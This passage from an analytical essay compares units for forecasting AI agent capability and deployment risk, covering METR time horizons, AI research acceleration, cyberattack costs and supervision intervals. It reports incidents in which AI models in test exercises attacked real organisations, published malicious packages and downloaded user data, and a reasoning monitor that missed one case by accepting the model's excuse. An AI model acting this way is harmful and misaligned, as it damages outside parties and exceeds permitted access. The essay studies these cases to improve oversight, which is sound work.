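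Lewis accepts that the numbers work equally well on either reading, and that time is what people pay for. The argument also doesn't affect forecasts of task length, since whether an agent can complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks by a given date does not depend on how the axis is drawn. Lewis's objection applies when the forecaster also claims that a 40-hour agent is ten times as capable as a four-hour one, or that every doubling is an equal advance. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes is direct evidence against equal advances.

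### Claims that progress is accelerating

Whether progress has accelerated can depend on the unit, because the comparison is between gains at different parts of the scale. Suppose the horizon is one hour in the first year, four in the second and 16 in the third. Progress speeds up in hours, from a gain of 3 to a gain of 12, but is steady in doublings, at two a year. On a benchmark whose hardest task takes four hours, the score rises more slowly in the third year because that year's model is already close to full marks.

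METR's data can confirm or refute the claim that horizons on its tasks, measured in human-expert time, now double about every 3.6 months instead of every seven. The claim that AI is improving twice as fast also requires the assumption that every doubling is an equal improvement in capability.

Many people find the second statement convincing because the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also started rising faster in 2024. Lewis thinks the two measures may share a fault. METR's score starts to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. An agent has to get many steps right to complete a longer task, so the same gain in accuracy per step raises its success rate more than it does on single-step tasks. If its accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 36%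 to 54%. A model improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to accelerate as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

The index may have a similar join between older and newer benchmarks. Evaluators introduced many benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards, just as developers released models trained to reason. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because it would look the same if the benchmarks became sharper and the models also accelerated. The explanation also can't account for any speed-up among models that had all already mastered the short tasks.

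The question matters for applying Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, capabilities must advance twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had roughly doubled in speed.

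From that doubling, Cotra works out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If better methods caused the whole speed-up, they must be arriving two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
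3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the present figure must be higher, perhaps ten times.

Any error in the original doubling carries into each step, and the second step squares it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3, which becomes 1.7 to 9 when squared. Lewis's argument adds an uncertainty that the interval may not include. If a point on the index now represented half as much real improvement as before, progress would have been steady, and Cotra's calculation would give no speed-up of labour.

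Nobody has shown that the index is distorted by that much, and it is not the only evidence. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure and doesn't depend on the index. METR also drew on other findings, but Anthropic redacted most of those that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether those findings avoid the problem.

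Lewis recommends arguing about specific quantities in their own units where possible, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly follows this approach. Alongside its own version of the index, it tracks how much the company's staff use agents relative to the cost of their labour, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. Everyone can agree on what it means for the number of experiments to double, although a rise in that number doesn't prove that research is going faster.

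### A fair test between units

A fair test of which unit gives better forecasts uses each unit to predict the same outcome, such as which tasks a future model will complete. Comparing the smoothness of their trend lines won't settle this, and neither will comparing their errors in their own units. A token forecast that is wrong by 10% and a human-time forecast that is wrong by 30% predict different things.

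The evaluator starts with one set of tasks and one set of runs, and sets aside every model released after a chosen date. The evaluator then assigns each task a length in each unit. Human-expert time is already known. For tokens, actions, clock time and money, the length can be the median amount that the earlier models used when they succeeded. The evaluator must not use the later models' runs to set these lengths, because those runs contain the results to be forecast.

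Some tasks will have no length in those four units, because no earlier model completed them. Leaving them out would make the test too easy, since a forecast is most useful for the tasks agents can't do yet. Before seeing any results, the evaluator therefore needs to choose a rule for these tasks, such as treating them as longer than every task an earlier model completed.

For each unit, the evaluator fits success curves to the earlier models and extends the trend in their horizons to the later release dates. This gives a probability that each later model will complete each task. The Brier score then measures how good the predictions were:

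Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and someone who always predicts 50% scores 0.25. With three invented tasks, the comparison might look like this:

| Task | Prediction from human time | Prediction from tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | Success |
| B | 60% | 80% | Success |
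| C | 30% | 60% | Failure |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.163 | |

Human-expert time performs best here, mainly because of task C. Three tasks are too few to support a conclusion, and even thousands of runs may provide little evidence if they come from only five or six later models. The evaluator should check whether leaving out any one model or family of tasks changes which unit performs best.

A further comparison would show whether forecasters need a unit of length at all. The evaluator can rank the tasks by how often the earlier models completed them and predict by extending the trend in the models' ability. If this predicts as well as human-expert time does, then timing people makes the forecast easier to interpret but no more accurate. The test doesn't require a scale with equal steps, because it scores only successes and failures.

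Nguyen and Fithian did part of such a test by scoring their curves on held-out families of tasks, using the Brier score among other measures. But they compared different curves for human-expert time, not different units, and used the same models for fitting and testing. Their results therefore show how well a curve generalizes to new tasks, not to future models.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of task difficulty could use tokens, recorded human steps or a fee instead of human time. They also propose that a useful unit should explain at least half of the variation in difficulty. Human-expert time meets this standard on METR's tasks as a whole, but not on those that take experts between 2 and 30 minutes.

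METR's public data include the human times, the results and the token counts, which anyone can convert to costs using the models' prices. So a researcher could compare human-expert time, tokens and money as units without running any new agents.

Forecasts should be scored on the outcome that matters to the decision. If the manager cares about future bills, the evaluator can forecast them both by extending the trend in bills and by converting the human-time trend with the formula, then check which forecast is closer to what the later models cost. Extending the trend in bills needs fewer assumptions, but the conversion may do better when one part of it changes suddenly. If a provider halves its prices, for example, the forecaster can update a(t) without changing the trend in horizons.

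## Matching the unit to the deployment risk

To predict harm, a forecaster has to ask how a harder task, a larger budget or a longer run would cause it. The answer differs between agents that automate AI research, agents that attack computer systems and agents that work without supervision, so each risk needs its own units.

### Automated AI research

If agents take over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for developers and governments to manage. Human-expert time is the best main unit for this risk because the agents would replace researchers' labour. METR's January note describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to labour with giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. This serial labour is worth much more than the parallel labour gained by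 hiring ten times as many people, but counts of tokens or agent-hours can't distinguish between the two.

A longer horizon doesn't speed up research by the same factor, though. METR's note points out that a better agent may need half as many interventions, but that its failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. For example, a researcher might need eight hours to do a task alone. With an agent, she spends an hour writing instructions, waiting and checking the result, and steps in four times for 15 minutes each. The task takes two hours, so she works four times as fast. The next agent has twice the horizon and needs only two interventions, but each takes 25 minutes. She now finishes in an hour and 50 minutes, so doubling the horizon has raised her speed-up only from 4 to about 4.4. METR says that an actual conversion from horizon to speed-up would need records of how people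 spend their time with agents, such as screen recordings.

Forecasts of full automation depend on even less certain assumptions. According to METR's note, the AI Futures timelines model has a parameter for how much horizon growth speeds up over time, and changing it alone moves the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The second unit should be the full cost of the research, including experiments. In an invented example, a project costs $60,000 in salaries and $40,000 in computing. If agents do the researchers' work at 3% of the human price, the total falls to $41,800, so the project is only 2.4 times cheaper even though the labour is 33 times cheaper. If the agents also need two and a half times as many experiments, the project costs $101,800, slightly more than it did with human researchers.

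Researchers disagree about how much the supply of computing for experiments will limit the effect of cheap labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's recent speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of experiments prevents extra labour from helping much, though he thinks the shortage could begin to matter later. Forecasters should therefore track spending on experiments separately from spending on models, because experiments could become the constraint even while spending on models keeps falling.

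Clock time matters too when a project depends on long training runs, but on its own it doesn't show whether an agent can do the research. Token and action counts are even less informative.

### Research tasks that need judgment

METR's horizons come mainly from tasks that a program can score. Much of a researcher's value comes from work that can't be scored this way, such as choosing what to investigate. Developers also find it harder to train models for such work, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

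The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear the bar without being useful, since METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Such ratings have no doubling time, and each one requires an expert to read the work.

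These results limit what a forecaster can infer about research from a horizon measured in human-expert time. An agent that completes half of METR's 40-hour programming tasks may still fail to produce a useful evaluation design, however long a person would need to produce one. A forecaster should report results on judgment tasks alongside the horizon, without combining them into one number. If agents can do all the programming but can't make the research choices, researchers will spend their time on those choices, and the speed-up will depend on how much of their work the choices made up before.

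### What METR relied on at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much research at Anthropic had already accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

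The main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

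The choice of models also affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Horizon charts that include only public models have the same limitation, because a developer does its research with the best models it has.

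AECI shows how fast capabilities are improving but not why. According to Cotra, a doubling of the pace meets the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy only if automation by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing or other inputs. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

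According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the 80% figure, and even access to the full data might not settle it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

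Another way to estimate acceleration is to count output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents must have more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. If agents write longer programs to do the same job, the line count rises without any extra research.

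For this risk, a human-time horizon helps predict which work agents could take over, while measures of research progress and inputs show whether research is speeding up.

### Cyberattack

An attacker can often profit from a success rate far below 50%, because there are many possible targets. If each attempt costs $40 and one in a hundred succeeds, a successful break-in costs $4,000 on average, and an attacker with $100,000 can expect 25 of them. The main unit for this risk is therefore money, used to estimate how many successes an attacker's budget will buy.

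A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to these rare successes. Under METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the imaginary agent with a 4-hour horizon has a 1% chance of completing a task that takes a human 396 hours. Under a constant failure rate, its chance falls to 1% at 27 hours. The two curves agree at 50%, but at the success rate this attacker needs, the task lengths they predict differ almost 15-fold. An evaluator therefore has to measure low success rates directly, with many attempts on many targets. Repeating an attack on one target adds less information than trying new targets, because an agent's attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome.

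The attacker's budget also affects what the agent can do. AISI's frontier cyber horizon was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million, and the larger budget costs only about $40 at the price AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore underestimate what the agent could do for almost any real attacker.

Attackers already use agents. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. A forecaster still has to assume a budget for each kind of attacker, and should publish the forecast at several budgets. An attacker using a stolen account may not pay for tokens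 at all, and is limited instead by how long the theft goes unnoticed.

Clock time is the second unit because defenders need time to respond. If a company takes six hours to notice an intruder and shut them out, shortening an attack from 20 hours to 10 makes no difference, but shortening it from 10 hours to 5 lets the attack succeed. A gradual fall in attack time can therefore cause a sudden rise in risk, at a different date for each defender.

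Defenders' time varies widely in real break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed and run it. The defenders in the other incidents were much slower. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. When it contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything, so an agent that attacks twice as fast is hardly more dangerous to organisations like these.

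Human-expert time would have been misleading in these cases. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and found no complex new vulnerabilities. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. The number of systems it could try mattered more than how difficult a system it could break into. Difficulty matters much more when an attacker wants to enter a specific, well-defended target, such as a bank, and a horizon measured at a large budget becomes useful again.

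### Unsupervised action

An agent working without supervision can do damage until someone checks it, so the main unit for this risk is clock time between human checks. The second unit is the number of actions that change something other people or systems rely on, because an agent that reads files for an hour is less worrying than one that sends emails for a minute.

Wang and colleagues treat tool calls, tokens, clock time and outside changes as separate components of a run's length. The run in which the agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner" lasted 22 minutes, but they conclude that its two outside changes are what matter. Someone approving every action would have had to read 98 requests, while someone approving only changes to shared systems would have had to read two and might well have questioned the first.

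Changes the agent makes to outside systems also remain after the run ends, so restarting it from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. They also cite cases where a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

The two units combine in a simple way. If an agent takes outside actions at a steady rate, then

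unchecked outside actions = outside actions per minute × minutes between checks

An agent that answers customer emails for a shop might send two a minute. If the owner checks every half hour, up to 60 emails can contain the same mistake before anyone sees it. With a model three times as fast, up to 180 can, even though the owner checks just as often and the emails are no harder to write. To keep the limit at 60, the owner would have to check every ten minutes.

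### How long deployed agents run

The best public figures on unsupervised running time come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study measures the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

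These figures don't show how capable the agent is. If better models were the only reason the longest turns grew, the growth should have come in jumps with each new model, but it was smooth. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Turns can also get shorter when a better model works faster or when several agents divide the work. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain part of the later fall in turn length.

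Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn length of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence for the conclusion because METR's horizon measures how long tasks take people. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already be close to the horizon.

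Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because they cover both success and supervision in the same setting. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of this change may reflect employees getting better at using the agent.

Turn length measures exposure better than it measures capability, but it's still imperfect because a user can watch a long turn closely or ignore a short one. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening. A forecaster who counted only approvals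 would conclude that they had largely stopped supervising.

The same study is one of the few sources on outside effects. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 98 actions would contain about one irreversible action and a run of 2,000 would contain 16. But a real run can be far from this average, since an agent without email access can't send any email. Anthropic could not tell which actions were part of simulations. About 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. The share was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

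### Whether any unit would have signalled the incidents

Anthropic's incidents can be used to test these units, because the company has published when the harmful actions occurred. In September 2026 Anthropic released a longer analysis of the break-ins and disclosed a fourth, from January. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The agent was told that there was no internet access, but not which systems it could attack.

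| Model | Actions in the run | First contact with real outside systems | Serious harm begins | Share of the run before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Action 30 | Action 1,395, publishing malicious packages | 74% |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | By action 597 | Action 772, breaking into other organisations' systems | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | About action 1,816 | Action 1,841, downloading user data | 89% |

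An alarm based on the total number of actions would not have worked. To stop Mythos 5 before it left the exercise, the alarm would have needed to go off within 30 actions, which would interrupt almost any useful run. Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found a real company with nearly the same name. Long runs were normal for these exercises, so length alone was weak evidence of danger.

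Regular human checks could have helped more with Mythos 5 than with Opus 4.7. If each run went at a steady pace and lasted between 10 and 34 hours, Mythos 5 spent 7 to 24 hours between choosing its plan and publishing the first package. A person checking every four hours would have had at least one chance to stop it. Opus 4.7 took 25 actions, or about 7 to 25 minutes, to get from finding the real company to downloading its users' email addresses. A person checking every half hour could have missed that.

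These times are rough because the pace was probably uneven. The internal model's practice machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, and the model found it gone at action 486. If the machine started when the run did, the first third of the actions took most of the time.

The checker would also have had to recognise the problem. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. A check therefore needs to cover the agent's actions as well as its explanations of them.

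Counting outside actions would have given the earliest warning. An exercise with no internet access should have none, so the first connection is a reason to stop, whatever the model's explanation. Nobody kept this count because Anthropic and its partner thought the exercises were isolated.

Even this signal is hard to use on a large scale. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for public addresses and other signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a second review by Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. Flagging outside contact alone therefore produces far too many alarms for people to read, unless the evaluator knows which contacts the task allows.

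Time and token limits stopped two of the models, but too late. Mythos 5's session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package, and the model in the January incident used up its token budget. These limits cap how much an agent can do, but they don't indicate when it starts doing harm.

None of these studies and incident reports ranks the units by how well they predict observed harm. The case for each unit rests on reasoning about how the harm would occur and on a handful of incidents. To test that reasoning, an evaluator would need the same measurements from many harmless runs, to compare how often each possible alarm is correct when it goes off.

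### Access, permissions and the model's aims

Task length, in any unit, leaves out some of the strongest influences on risk, such as what the model can access. Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. In a separate incident that the UK's AISI reported in August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The same model, with the same task and budget, could not have reached those systems from an isolated machine.

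Instructions about permission had a large effect too. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from the middle, with and without small changes. Without changes, the model interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real and access as permitted.

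The effect of an instruction can fade as a run continues. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, the model stopped its harmful activity 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. So stating these limits at the start of a long run may protect less than repeating them before a risky action.

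Giving a model a way to stop can matter as much as setting a limit. When Anthropic offered the internal model a command for abandoning an impossible task, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The model in the January incident had tried to give up when its target became unreachable, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run.

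Models also differ in how far they will go to finish a task. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the models Anthropic compared, so a longer horizon need not mean worse behaviour. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the incidents, Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. A model with harmful aims of its own could do more damage with the same number of actions.

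A forecast of risk therefore needs a description of the deployment beside its units:

| Risk | Main unit | Second unit | What to report with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Human-expert time, at a stated success rate | Full cost, including experiments, failed runs and checking | Results on judgment tasks; whether the data include internal models; growth in computing and staff; how much human work remains |
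| Cyberattack | Money the attacker can spend | Clock time from the start of the attack to its success | Success rate per target; number and difficulty of targets; how quickly defenders detect and respond; whether the model's safeguards were on |
| Unsupervised action | Clock time between human checks | Number of actions with outside effects | Access and permissions; which actions people can reverse; what each check covers; how the model behaves when it can't finish the task within its permissions |
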